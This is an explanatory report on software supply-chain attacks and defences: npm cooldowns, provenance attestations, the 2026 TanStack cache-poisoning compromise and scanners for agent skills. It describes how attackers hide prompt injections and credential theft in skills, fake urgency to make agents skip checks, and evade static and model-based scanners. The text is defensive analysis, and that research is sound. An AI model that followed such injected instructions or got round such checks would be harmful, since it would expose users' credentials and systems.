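Several victims have published exact times. The maintainer of Axios, a JavaScript library for web requests with about 100 million downloads a week, gave a timeline of its March 2026 compromise, which Solar Designer (2026) copied to the oss-security mailing list. Bitwarden, which makes a password manager, also gave a timeline for its command-line program. TanStack's *Postmortem* covers the May 2026 attack. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* gives the time for chalk and debug, two small packages that many programs use. StepSecurity analysed the October LiteLLM release, and Chehab's account of the Postman infection describes the longest case.

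| Malicious release | Time available | Account | 1 hour | 1 day | 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chalk, debug and others, September 2025 | About 2 h | GitHub | No | Yes | Yes |
| Postman's packages, November 2025 | 6 to 11 h | Chehab | No | Yes | Yes |
| Axios 1.14.1, March 2026 | 2 h 54 min | Maintainer, in Solar Designer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Axios 0.30.4, March 2026 | About 2 h 15 min | Maintainer, in Solar Designer | No | Yes | Yes |
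| Bitwarden CLI 2026.4.0, April 2026 | 1 h 33 min | Bitwarden | No | Yes | Yes |
| 84 TanStack releases, May 2026 | Over 1 h 40 min, probably several hours | TanStack | No | Almost certainly | Yes |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0, October 2026 | At most 1 h 39 min | StepSecurity | Unclear | Yes | Yes |

The last three columns show whether a wait of that length would have avoided the release completely. Where an hour would not have, it would still have reduced the exposure, in Bitwarden's case to 33 minutes. The times are not exact to the minute. Endor Labs, for example, puts Axios 1.14.1 at about three and a half hours, but using that figure would not change any entry in the last three columns.

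TanStack's figure is open-ended because finding a malicious release and removing it are separate steps. An outside researcher publicly reported the releases at about 19:50 UTC, half an hour after the first appeared. TanStack could not withdraw most of them itself, because npm does not let publishers remove packages that others depend on. At about 21:00 it began marking them as deprecated, which warns users but does not stop an installation. It then had to wait hours for npm to delete the files.

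Waiting would have mattered most at Postman, where a one-day wait on the build server would have kept out the infected AsyncAPI packages, which were only about five hours old. The worm would not have got Postman's publishing token from that build, and the Postman package that led the November wave's infections might have stayed clean.

The table makes waiting look better than it is, because it lists attacks that somebody noticed quickly. Nesbitt reports that all but two of the ten attacks Woodruff examined lasted less than a week. GitHub cites a review of 21 incidents from 2018 to 2026, in which waiting could have filtered out the majority, but does not give the number. The Tensorlake release of October 2026 was still on npm when StepSecurity published its warning. Waiting one day therefore gives most of the benefit against fast attacks, and waiting a week adds some protection against slower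 ones. For a small team, seven days is a reasonable default.

### If everyone waits, who finds the malware?

Critics of waiting periods argue that early users serve as the alarm, and that if everybody waited a week, the discovery would simply come a week later. This would be right if most discoveries came from people who had been harmed. In the recent npm attacks, many came from companies and researchers who examine new releases as they appear, whether or not anybody has installed them. StepSecurity says it reported the malicious Axios versions to npm after its own staff had detected them. The maintainer's timeline puts the first outside detections about 40 minutes after the first bad version. *TanStack and the provenance gap* reports that Socket's scanner flagged the TanStack releases within six minutes. (Its author also offers a tool that enforces waits, and so has an interest in the argument.)

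Still, some attacks are discovered only because somebody runs the code. TanStack considers itself lucky that the payload broke its tests, and thinks a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer. In the forum discussion *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, one participant credits a waiting period with limiting the damage from the 2024 backdoor in xz, a compression tool found on most Linux systems. Linux distributions hold new versions back for testing, so the backdoor had not reached most stable systems. But it was discovered by an engineer who was running one of the early versions and noticed that logins had become slow.

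If everyone waited before installing updates, they would be protected from the malicious ones that scanners find, but some of those that scanners miss would be discovered later, by an unknown amount of time. Tanaka and colleagues studied who adopts waiting periods and left the effects of waiting to later work.

### Urgent fixes

A security fix is also a new release, so waiting to install it leaves a known hole open for longer. Sonatype, which sells tools that judge releases by other means, objects in *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* that a waiting period treats a trusted maintainer's urgent fix the same way as an attacker's release. Vishal Agarwal of Averlo, quoted by ReversingLabs, sees a structural conflict between patching quickly and holding software to exact versions.

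Most tools exempt security updates from the wait. Dependabot proposes these updates at once and turns off the project's own wait for them in pnpm and Yarn. Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts the wait automatically when the version in use has a published security warning. Cargo, Rust's package manager, is testing a stricter design in which the developer names the exact new version and the lockfile records that choice, so there is no list of exempt packages to forget about.

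These exemptions work only once somebody has published a warning, so a fix that a maintainer releases without one waits like any other update. The harm from waiting also depends on how fast a team normally updates. Tanaka and colleagues cite earlier research which found that many developers were unaware of security warnings or reluctant to act on them, and that developers left many of Dependabot's security updates unmerged. Three more days change little for a team like that, but a wait without an exemption would leave a team that normally patches within hours exposed for much longer.

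An agent should not grant the exemption itself. An attacker can use a web page or an error message to claim that an update is urgent, and an agent that believes the claim will skip the wait for the release the attacker wants it to install. The host can instead check for a published warning about the installed version and confirm that the warning lists the new release as the fix.

### Attackers who outlast the wait

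A patient attacker can publish malicious code and leave it inactive until after the waiting period. Cuttlesoft's *four supply chain attacks in three weeks is not a coincidence* (2026) describes a buyer who acquired more than 30 WordPress website add-ons, put backdoors in them and left them inactive for eight months, longer than any practical waiting period. The account comes from a software company's blog, not an investigator, but GitHub also acknowledges that waiting does little against dormant backdoors and sabotage by a maintainer.

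GitHub adds compromised build systems to that list, which is too pessimistic. TanStack's release process was compromised, but outsiders noticed the malicious releases within half an hour, so even a one-day wait would almost certainly have kept them out. Waiting works whenever a malicious release is found and removed before the wait ends, however the attacker published it.

Outlasting a wait also increases the attacker's risk of being caught. If a release stays quiet for a week, scanners have that week to examine the file, and the real maintainer has time to notice a version that he or she did not publish. The delay is riskier for a worm that spreads through stolen publishing tokens than it was for the buyer of the WordPress add-ons, who owned them and could not lose access through somebody else's password change.

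## Checking signatures and provenance

A file's age and hash don't show who made it. A date library could have been public for eight days and have its hash in the clinic's lockfile, yet still have come from an attacker. Signatures and provenance attestations let a host check where a file came from before installing it, without running any of its code. But a valid attestation establishes less than many users assume, and in 2026 attackers published several batches of malware with valid attestations.

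### Four claims about one file

People use words such as "signed" and "verified" for four different claims.

| Claim | Evidence for it | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The file is unaltered | Its hash matches a recorded hash | Somebody recorded the hash of a malicious file |
| A certain person or build job signed it | The signature fits that identity's key | A thief was using the identity |
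| A certain system built it from a certain source | A provenance attestation | The source was malicious, or an attacker interfered with the build |
| The content is harmless | Only an examination of the content | The examination missed something |

According to Help Net Security's *PyPI makes release attestations easier to find with new security tab* (2026), a publish attestation on PyPI identifies the trusted publisher that uploaded a file. A build attestation links the file to its source commit, build platform and build instructions. If a release has only publish attestations, users can check who uploaded it but not what went into it.

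### From the build job to the installer

Most new attestations on npm and PyPI rely on Sigstore, an open-source service that lets a build job sign files without keeping a long-term signing key. On npm, a release goes through these steps:

1. The maintainer registers a trusted publisher by giving npm the GitHub owner, the repository and the filename of the workflow that may publish the package.
2. When the workflow runs, GitHub issues the job a short-lived identity token. GitHub signs the token, which names the repository, workflow and branch.
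3. The job creates a temporary pair of keys and sends the public one to Sigstore's certificate authority, together with proof of its identity. The authority checks GitHub's signature and issues a certificate that ties the key to this workflow for ten minutes.
4. The job signs the attestation with its temporary private key. The attestation contains the package file's hash, the source commit, the workflow and the build platform.
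5. Sigstore enters the signature in a public log that is designed to reveal any later change. The time of the entry shows that the certificate was still valid, so people can check the signature long after the certificate has expired.
6. npm compares the job's identity with the registered publisher. If they match, npm gives the job a publishing credential that expires within minutes, and the job uploads the release.
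7. The installer hashes the downloaded file and compares the result with the hash in the attestation. It checks the signature, the certificate and the log entry, and then compares the repository, workflow and builder with the ones it expects.

A program can do all of this except decide what to expect. The command `npm audit signatures` confirms that an attestation is genuine, but it can't determine which repository the clinic's date library should come from. An agent should not rely on the package's own manifest for this, since an attacker who made the package also wrote the manifest. The attestation of an earlier release that a developer has approved is a better reference.

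PyPI now makes some of these comparisons and shows a warning on a project's page if a release comes from a different repository or workflow than the previous one, if only some of its files have attestations, or if the project has stopped providing them. An organisation may have renamed itself or moved its code, so a warning is a reason to hold the release for a person to review, not proof of an attack.

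A missing attestation is weaker evidence. Many older releases have none, and InfoQ (2026) reports that trusted publishing on npm is still optional and that projects have adopted it unevenly. If the clinic rejected every package without provenance, it probably couldn't build its website. It could more easily reject a release without provenance when earlier releases of the same package had it. This rule blocks a release that a thief uploads from his own machine using a stolen token, and pnpm can enforce it through its `trustPolicy` setting.

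A person could hardly make these comparisons for everything that agents install. Bloom Security estimates, based on its own customers, that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical machine and close to 350 on a developer's, not counting dependencies (Help Net Security, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, 2026).

### What trusted publishing takes away from a worm

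A worm that infects a build server cannot steal a publishing token that isn't stored there. If Postman had used trusted publishing and removed its old token, the November 2025 worm would not have found that token in the build.

Setting up trusted publishing on npm does not remove a project's old tokens. According to npm's documentation, npm accepts releases from the workflow a maintainer has authorised in addition to those that people publish with tokens or by hand. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) instead told maintainers that npm would accept releases only from that workflow. To block publishing with tokens, which is how worms publish, a maintainer must choose the setting that requires a second login step and disallows tokens, and then revoke the old tokens.

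The same documentation claimed that the short-lived tokens could not be extracted or reused. An attacker disproved this in May 2026.

### The TanStack compromise

TanStack's web libraries already used trusted publishing when they were attacked. According to heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack*, Socket connects the attack to Mini Shai-Hulud, a campaign that had been running on npm and PyPI since April 29 and had recently hit packages related to the software company SAP. Socket suspects a group called TeamPCP.

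According to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages*, the attack began on May 10. The attacker copied the TanStack Router repository under another name (a "fork" on GitHub) and proposed a harmless-looking change from the copy. One of TanStack's workflows measured how much each proposed change would add to the library's size. Like PostHog's flawed workflow in 2025, it ran code from an outsider, and it did so with some of the repository's privileges.

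The attacker's code could write to a cache, although it could not publish anything. Build jobs save downloaded packages in a cache so that the next job doesn't have to download them again, and GitHub let the size-measuring workflow and the release workflow share one. The attacker's code put malicious files in that shared cache.

The next day, the maintainers merged unrelated changes, which started the release workflow. The workflow restored the cache and ran the attacker's files during its tests. The release job had permission to request a publishing identity, and the malicious code read the resulting token from the job's memory. The code then published to npm directly, without waiting for the workflow's publishing step.

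The attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, two of each, on May 11, between about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC according to OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), a GitHub-reviewed advisory. The attacker had not edited the release workflow, and TanStack found that nobody had stolen an npm token from it.

Like the earlier npm worms, the payload stole credentials and spread through its victims' packages. It eventually reached more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral and the automation company UiPath.

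The malicious manifests contained another false sign of origin. They listed an extra component at an address in TanStack's GitHub repository, identified by its full commit hash, but the commit was in the attacker's fork. The address worked because GitHub serves commits from every fork under the original repository's address. An agent that copies a skill from GitHub by commit hash could be misled in the same way, so it should also check that the commit belongs to a branch of the official repository.

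### "Build Level 3", or Level 2?

All 84 versions had genuine attestations that named TanStack's repository, its release workflow and its main branch. Several reports called them "valid SLSA Build Level 3 attestations". SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard that uses cumulative levels to grade how far people can rely on a build's provenance.

| Build level | What it requires | What it makes harder |
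|---|---|---|
| 1 | The producer supplies provenance | Mistakes, such as releasing from the wrong commit |
| 2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance | Forging provenance after the build |
| 3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing secrets out of their reach | Tampering from inside the build or from another build |

SLSA rejects the reports in its own account of the attack and puts npm's built-in provenance at Level 2. Level 3 has three isolation requirements that the TanStack build did not meet. A build must not be able to put false entries in a cache that another build uses, reach the platform's secrets (such as the key that signs provenance), or affect the environment of a later build. The attacker poisoned the cache, took the signing identity from the job's memory, and carried code from one workflow run into the next.

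The SLSA project has an interest in defending its standard, but its explanation fits what happened, and anyone can check it against these requirements. The reports that cited Level 3 implied that the strongest grade of provenance had failed, but TanStack's build had not reached that level.

Level 2 still helps against lookalike packages, because an attacker who registers one cannot produce provenance that names the real project's repository. To reach Level 3 on GitHub, developers currently have to call a shared workflow instead of writing their own. SLSA points out that this moves trust to whoever controls the shared workflow.

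Even Level 3 would not have fixed the workflow that ran a stranger's code. An attacker could still use such a workflow to steal other credentials.

### What would have stopped the TanStack releases

An installer that required a valid attestation would have accepted all 84 versions. Also requiring the expected repository, workflow, branch and builder would not have helped, because the attacker used the real ones. A rule that blocks new versions lacking the provenance earlier versions had would also have let them through.

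However, the malware broke TanStack's tests, so both workflow runs failed. A run that fails its tests should not produce a release, yet dozens of new versions appeared on npm while these two were in progress. SLSA says that standard provenance checkers ignore whether the run succeeded, and that an alert for publications from failed runs would have exposed the attack within minutes.

SLSA also suggests that such an alert could have shortened the exposure by hours. That is probably too optimistic, since most of the delay came from removing the releases, not finding them. The signal would be more useful to an installer. An npm attestation links to the workflow run, and anyone can look up how a public run ended. A mirror that held back releases from failed runs would have kept out all 84 versions. It would have to wait for each run to finish, but even a one-day waiting period allows enough time.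 However, a more careful attacker would leave the tests working, and the malicious releases would then pass this check.

### When the recorded source is malicious

At TanStack, the attacker interfered with the build. In three later attacks, the attacker controlled an account that could change the source, and the attestations correctly recorded the malicious commits.

On June 1, 2026, an attacker used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to publish malware in at least 32 of the company's npm packages. Together, the packages had about 80,000 weekly downloads, according to Unit 42, a security research group. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* explains that the attacker put a counterfeit release workflow on short-lived branches and never touched the protected main branch. npm's trusted-publisher settings specify a repository, a workflow filename and optionally a deployment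 environment, but not a branch, so a file with the right name on a temporary branch was enough to publish the malware. The attestations recorded the unusual branch, so an installer could have noticed it by checking them.

The August 4 worm started with keyv, a caching library with about 127 million weekly downloads. SC Media's *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm*, a commentary column, reports that the attacker took over the maintainer's GitHub account, pushed malicious code to the main branch and published a release with valid provenance. It counts more than 1,280 affected packages, about three times Microsoft's figure. The column argues that after the earlier waves, developers had begun to treat proof of where a package came from as proof of good intentions.

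The third attack hit a tool server for AI agents, `@dforge-core/dforge-mcp`. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, the security company CloudSEK found that an attacker used the maintainer's account for 105 minutes on September 9. The attacker changed the release workflow to run on any push to the main branch, and 14 minutes later let it publish without supervision. The malicious version was the latest on npm for just under 36 minutes. Its payload ran when a host started the tool server, so a machine that had only installed the package was not yet affected.

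Attackers have several ways to get such accounts. Adventures in Nodeland, a newsletter by a maintainer, describes a campaign in which strangers asked the maintainers of some of the most-used JavaScript packages to install fake "review software".

SLSA's source track addresses this kind of attack. It records who was involved in getting a commit into the repository, whether the branch was protected and whether the change met the project's review rules. The build levels cover the later step, in which a platform turns the commit into a package. A host can require evidence about the source as well as the build.

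The table compares the checks an installer could make. The entries for review and rebuilding are inferences from the published accounts.

| Check | TanStack, May | Red Hat, June | keyv, August | dforge-mcp, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation is valid | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Repository and workflow name are as expected | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Branch is as expected | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
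| Release workflow has not changed since the last release | Passes | Fails | Not known | Fails |
| A second person reviewed the commit | Passes | Fails | Probably fails | Probably fails |
| The workflow run succeeded | Fails | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| An independent rebuild gives the same file | Fails | Probably passes | Probably passes | Probably passes |

Requiring a second reviewer would have helped in three of the four cases, but many packages have only one maintainer, and a host that insisted on review could not use those packages. A program can compare the workflow file with its previous version without the maintainer's cooperation, because the attestation identifies the commit to fetch the file from. CloudSEK recommends that projects set an alert for changes to whatever starts their release workflow. At dforge-mcp, such an alert would have come 14 minutes before the workflow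 could publish.

### A trusted name that someone else could claim

Trusted publishing also depends on npm identifying the right repository. In October 2026, Bloom Security disclosed that an attacker could have published new versions of more than 1,500 npm packages without stealing any credentials. Together the packages had more than a million downloads a month.

npm had recorded each trusted repository by its owner and name, as in `clinic/booking`. GitHub also gives every repository and owner a permanent number and includes both numbers in the identity token, but npm did not check them. If the clinic renamed its GitHub account, somebody else could take the old account name, create a repository called `booking` and add a workflow file with the expected filename. npm would then let that workflow publish the clinic's package. Bloom tested the whole attack on a package and repositories of its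 own.

*GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (Lakshmanan, 2026) reports that npm stopped relying on a repository's name once somebody had published the package from that repository. The packages at risk were therefore those whose maintainers had registered a repository, never published from it, and later moved, renamed or deleted it.

A release made this way would also carry a valid attestation. Help Net Security advises users to check that the attestation names the repository they expect. That check works if they expect the project's new address, but a host that still stores the old address would find a match. Comparing the permanent numbers instead avoids this problem.

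GitHub already knew that names were unsafe for this purpose. In April, it announced that identity tokens for cloud services would include the permanent numbers in the field those services check, because otherwise a new owner of an old name could gain access to the previous owner's cloud resources (GitHub, 2026). Bloom reported the npm flaw on June 6, and GitHub confirmed it three days later. Bloom says it received its last reply on July 8 and sent six more messages without an answer.

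GitHub announced its fix on October 2. A new trusted-publisher registration now expires after 48 hours unless someone uses it to publish, and the first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub's statement does not make clear whether npm also tied older registrations to their repositories' permanent identities. Bloom says npm's connection to GitLab has the same weakness. Maintainers can list their registrations with `npm trust list` and remove any that point to a repository they no longer control.

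Bloom does not know whether anybody exploited the flaw. It stopped a customer's agent from installing one of the exposed packages, according to *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026). This shows that agents try to install such packages, but the package may not have been infected.

With the same fix, npm stopped accepting identity tokens from workflows that a GitHub comment can start. It already refused tokens from the type of workflow that let the TanStack attacker in, but that restriction would not have prevented the attacker's releases, because the attacker took the token from the proper release workflow.

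### Putting a person back into the release

After these attacks, some maintainers doubt that automatic builds should publish packages. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, says the most secure option today is to publish from a maintainer's own computer with strong two-factor authentication. It recommends this for security-critical libraries with a few trusted maintainers, because the process has fewer hidden parts that can fail than a build system does.

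npm generates a provenance attestation automatically only when a build job publishes a public package from a public repository through trusted publishing. If a careful maintainer publishes from a laptop instead, the release lacks that attestation, and a host cannot distinguish it from one uploaded with stolen credentials from provenance alone.

With staged publishing, the build job uploads a release, but users cannot install it until a maintainer approves it. According to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026), a maintainer can approve a staged release only after npm has finished scanning it for malware. If TanStack had allowed its build job only to stage releases, the 84 releases made with the stolen token would have needed a maintainer's approval. However, maintainers have to opt in to staged publishing, and it would protect less against an attacker who also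 controlled the approving maintainer's npm account.

Some developers want authors to sign packages with their own keys, so that a build system could not publish under an author's name on its own. InfoQ reports that npm has declined this for a decade because it would deter contributors.

### Rebuilding the package independently

Another way to test provenance is to build the package again. A rebuilder is an independent party that takes the source commit named in the attestation, builds it on its own machines and compares the result with the file in the registry. A rebuild of the TanStack packages would have lacked the attacker's payload, which came from the poisoned cache, not the project's source. A host can also install the rebuilder's copy instead of the original build.

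The comparison is simple only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source and tools always produce an identical file. Many builds are not, for example because they write the current time into the file, pack its contents in a different order each time or use whichever version of a tool is newest that day. A rebuilder has to remove or ignore such differences, and a real change could go unnoticed wherever it ignores one. The extra builds also cost money.

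A match shows that the file came from the stated source and tools. It would not have exposed the malicious code at keyv, because a clean rebuild would presumably have reproduced that code.

Compromised tools can also mislead both builders at once. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained how in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He described a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run) with two hidden additions. The first inserted a secret password into the login program when the compiler compiled it. The second inserted both additions into any new copy of the compiler that it compiled.

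Once such a compiler exists, its author can delete the additions from the source code. Anyone who reads the source will find nothing wrong, but the existing compiler will put the additions back into every new version of itself that it compiles. Two organisations that rebuild the login program with this compiler will get identical files, both containing the secret password. Matching files don't show that the compiler is safe, because both organisations used the same one.

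Rebuilders therefore need tools from a different source. David A. Wheeler later devised a test for compilers that builds the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the builds are reproducible and neither compiler has been tampered with, the final file should match the suspect compiler exactly.

JavaScript projects face a more ordinary version of Thompson's problem because their build tools are often npm packages. A rebuilder that downloads the same poisoned release of a tool may reproduce the attack. Pinning the tools to older versions and downloading them from a separate mirror reduces this risk.

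### Skills, tool servers and model files

Signing is most developed for tool servers distributed as npm or PyPI packages, because they can use all the methods described so far. They also have the same weaknesses, as the dforge-mcp release showed. A remote tool server is harder to verify because the host connects to it over the network and never receives the program, so there is no file to hash. An encrypted connection confirms the server's address, but the operator can change the program at any time.

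A skill copied from GitHub comes without an attestation unless its author has made one. GitHub workflows can create attestations for any file they build, so an author could pack a skill's folder into an archive and attest to the archive. The host would then have to check the archive before the agent read any of it. But some skills tell the agent to fetch further instructions from a web page. The attestation does not cover that page, and the page's owner can rewrite it after the check.

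In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, which also hosts SLSA and Sigstore, released version 1.0 of its tool for signing model files. The tool hashes every file in a model's folder, lists the hashes in one document and signs that document, either through Sigstore or with a key the publisher already has. Users can then detect changed, missing or substituted files. Because the tool works on whole folders, it could in principle sign skills as well.

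A signature on a model identifies its publisher but doesn't show what data or training produced it. Somebody who trains a model to misbehave on a certain phrase can sign it like any other. It is also hard to check how a large model was made by rebuilding it, because training it again takes far more computing power than compiling a package, and the resulting weights seldom match exactly. For the clinic's small language-detection model, a simpler check is enough for now. A developer downloads the model once from the publisher's official page, and the build server accepts only files with the same hashes.

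## Scanning the code and the instructions without running them

At keyv and dforge-mcp, the attackers put their code into the projects' own source, and the attestations recorded it correctly. To find such code, a host has to examine the content itself. A static scan does this without running the files, so it can finish before a package manager starts an install script or an agent reads a skill. Skills are harder to scan than packages because the harmful part may be an ordinary English sentence. Several research groups tested scanners on skills in 2026 and got very different results.

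### One harmless skill in five stages

ClawHub hosts a skill called scald/granola, which copies a user's meeting notes into local files. It fetches the notes with a desktop app's session token, a string that proves the user has already logged in. Suppose the clinic's developers want a similar skill. Its folder contains a page of instructions, a settings file with the address of the notes service, a Python script and a compressed archive of page templates. The skill is harmless, but it reads a credential and sends it over the network, as credential-stealing malware would.

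The scanner first lists the files, opens the archive and decodes any encoded text it recognises. If it can't open a file, it should report the file as unread, because the later stages will have no information about it. In the notes skill, the archive contains only templates.

Next, the scanner compares each file's hash with the hashes of known malware and searches the files for suspicious patterns. *SkillsMetric* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 50 such patterns, including commands that run other commands and the places where programs keep passwords. It also measures how random the bytes look, because encrypted or encoded data looks more random than ordinary text. The notes skill matches no known malware, but it triggers two rules, one for reading a credential and one for making a network request.

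These two actions matter more if they involve the same data, so the scanner then traces the token from the file where the script reads it, through each variable and function, to the network request. The trace may have to cross several files. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill that claims to collect diagnostic information. Its instructions tell the agent to prepare a bundle of files, its settings add the user's cloud credentials to the bundle, and its script uploads the result, so no single file reveals the theft. In the notes skill, the scanner finds a complete path from the token to the network, which is the strongest warning so far.

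The fourth stage compares the skill's stated purpose with its actual abilities. According to the instructions, the skill uses the app's login token to fetch notes, and the address in the settings belongs to the notes service, so the two agree. They would not agree if the instructions left out the token or described the skill as a spelling checker.

Finally, a language model reads the instructions and the code together, often along with the earlier findings. It can assess whether a notes skill has a good reason to send this token to this address. A sensible result would be to pass the skill and tell the user what access it needs. Something close to this happened with the real skill, scald/granola. One of ClawHub's scanners gave it a risk score of 100, and the registry's final review judged it clean. *ClawHub Security Signals* considers both results correct, because the score describes the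 access a user accepts, not wrongdoing by the skill's author.

If an attacker copied the clinic's skill and changed only the address in the settings file, the copy would steal tokens. The rules and the data trace would produce almost the same findings for the copy as for the original. Only checking who owns the address would distinguish the two.

### ClawHub's scanners and how often they disagree

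In February 2026, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal would scan every skill published on ClawHub, the registry OpenClaw runs. Researchers had already found hundreds of malicious skills there. VirusTotal is a Google-owned service that checks files with about 70 antivirus programs. According to The Hacker News, ClawHub originally looked up each skill's hash in VirusTotal's database and uploaded the skill if the hash was unknown. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then read the skill, starting with the main instruction file and including any scripts that file referred to (VirusTotal, 2026). ClawHub approved benign skills automatically, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones. It also rescanned every active skill daily. OpenClaw warned that a cleverly hidden instruction might get through.

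By the end of May, ClawHub was combining three kinds of scanner.

| Scanner | What it examines | What it tends to miss | Share of skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Bundled files and the reputation of web addresses | Instructions that give the agent too much authority | 7.7% |
| Static rules | Patterns in text and code, such as exposed passwords and dangerous commands | The purpose of a command | 6.6% |
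| SkillSpector, from the chip company NVIDIA | Instructions and declared abilities, partly with a language model | Known malware, and code it does not receive | 48.7% |

In the last step, which ClawHub calls ClawScan, a language model received all three results and information about the skill's origin and moderation history, then classified the skill as clean, suspicious or malicious.

On May 31, 2026, Koc and colleagues collected three scanners' results for the latest versions of 67,453 public skills. At least one scanner had flagged 35,600 of them, but 82 percent of these were flagged by only one. All three had flagged just 468. For any two scanners, at most 10.4 percent of the skills flagged by either were flagged by both, only slightly more agreement than chance would produce.

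Low agreement does not show that any of the scanners is wrong. SkillSpector mostly warns about access and authority, and a skill can have wide access without containing malware. Antivirus programs also have little to examine in most of them, since only a tenth of the skills on ClawHub include code files.

Koc and colleagues also argue that the scanners specialise. The better evidence comes from the 25,504 suspicious skills, of which SkillSpector flagged 75 percent and VirusTotal 13 percent. Few of these skills can lack a SkillSpector result. Of the 206 skills with a malicious verdict, VirusTotal flagged 150 and SkillSpector flagged 14, but those 14 were the only ones for which SkillSpector had a result, so the difference may come mainly from missing scans.

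The verdicts don't establish which scanner was right, so the data can be used to compare ClawHub's scanners with one another but not to calculate a detection rate for any of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 issued nearly all the verdicts, and the published data contains no human labels to check them against. SkillSpector also uses a language model, so its result may match a verdict because both models made the same mistake. For 50 of the 206 "malicious" verdicts, no scanner had flagged anything, and ClawScan relied on the skill's origin and history. The "malicious" label also covers more than malware. One skill received it for openly promoting ways around websites' bot detection, which may not harm the person who installs it. Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, say that the labels are not ground truth and suggest that people review the disputed cases.

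### One scanner, four results

To measure a scanner's detection rate, researchers need skills already known to be malicious or harmless. Three groups built such sets and used them to test Skill Scanner, an open-source tool from the network company Cisco. *MALSKILLS* used 100 malicious skills from publicly reported attacks on ClawHub and 100 popular harmless ones. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) tested Skill Scanner on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills, once without a language model and once with a small one. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) merged 13 public collections into a set of 9,740 skills and tested scanners on the skills from three of those collections.

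| Test | How the researchers ran Cisco's scanner | Malicious skills flagged | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MALSKILLS* | With GPT-5.3-Codex | 93 of 100 | 22 of 100 |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Without a language model; one alert was enough | 73 of 80 | 33 of 60 |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | With the small model Qwen3 8B | 68 of 80 | 40 of 60 |
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | On instruction text only; only serious alerts counted | About 21 of 839 | 6 of 545 |

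The same product's detection rate ranges from 2.5 to 93 percent. Much of the gap comes from the alert threshold. A team that holds every skill with even one alert will also hold many harmless ones, but waiting for a serious alert may let nearly everything through. *MaliciousSkillBench* also withheld the scripts, so its figure is weak evidence of how well the product detects malware in code. The *MALSKILLS* set probably made detection easier, because its malicious skills came from previously reported attacks.

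Two other scanners in *MaliciousSkillBench* did no better. SkillSpector, which the researchers ran without its language model, flagged none of the malicious skills. SkillFortify flagged a quarter of the malicious ones and half of the harmless ones.

The same researchers also trained simple programs to classify skills by their words. The best program flagged 9 percent of the harmless skills from the collections used in training. On other collections, it still caught 96 percent of the malicious skills but flagged 62 percent of the harmless ones. It had apparently learned how certain collections describe harmless skills and treated unfamiliar styles as malicious. A scanner can therefore perform well in its developer's test and still be unusable on another registry. The labels themselves are also inconsistent, with 34 skills marked malicious in one collection and harmless in another.

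### Which attacks a scan finds

Chen and colleagues set out to map what a static scan can and cannot detect. They made 266 malicious skills of 16 types, mostly by inserting payloads into real skills, and added 2,000 harmless ones. Their scanner, which uses no language model, rates each skill in five ways and adds up the ratings:

score = 0.15 × suspicious patterns + 0.20 × unusual statistics + 0.30 × data flow + 0.15 × unusual code libraries + 0.10 × mismatch with the stated purpose + bonus

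The bonus is 5 points if two independent ratings raise an alarm and 10 points if three or more do. The scanner flags a skill at a score of 25 out of 100. Data flow has the largest weight because a complete path from a secret to the network is rare in harmless skills. Such a path alone can push the score over the threshold. Mismatch has a low weight because many harmless skills have poor descriptions of what they can do.

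Overall, the scanner flagged 62 percent of the malicious skills, but the rate depended heavily on the type of attack.

| Type of attack | Samples | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sending private data out | 28 | 93% |
| Harmful command in plain text | 29 | 83% |
| Encoded payload | 29 | 45% |
| Prompt injection (instructions that manipulate the agent) | 12 | 42% |
| Script from a remote address | 29 | 28% |
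| Destroying files on the user's machine | 11 | 0% |

The scanner caught none of the 11 file-destruction samples because they used the same ordinary commands that clean-up scripts use to delete folders, so none of the five ratings rose. With so few samples, the true detection rate could still be as high as about a quarter. The prompt injections that the scanner did catch contained blocks of code, which triggered the alarm.

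Chen and colleagues made these attacks themselves, and real attackers may disguise theirs better. The researchers also scanned 138,133 real skills and flagged 1.75 percent. The highest-scoring skills were mostly legitimate security tools, such as programs for testing a company's defences, which need dangerous-looking commands to function.

### Language models as scanners

A language model can read an instruction that contains no code, so it should help most where rules fail. *SkillVetBench* (2026) reports the clearest result in its favour. Of 19 prompt-injection skills, VirusTotal flagged none, ClawScan flagged 3, and the paper's own language-model judge flagged all 19. The judge also correctly classified the other 59 malicious skills and the 22 harmless ones. The paper warns that a perfect score on 100 skills doesn't prove the judge is perfect.

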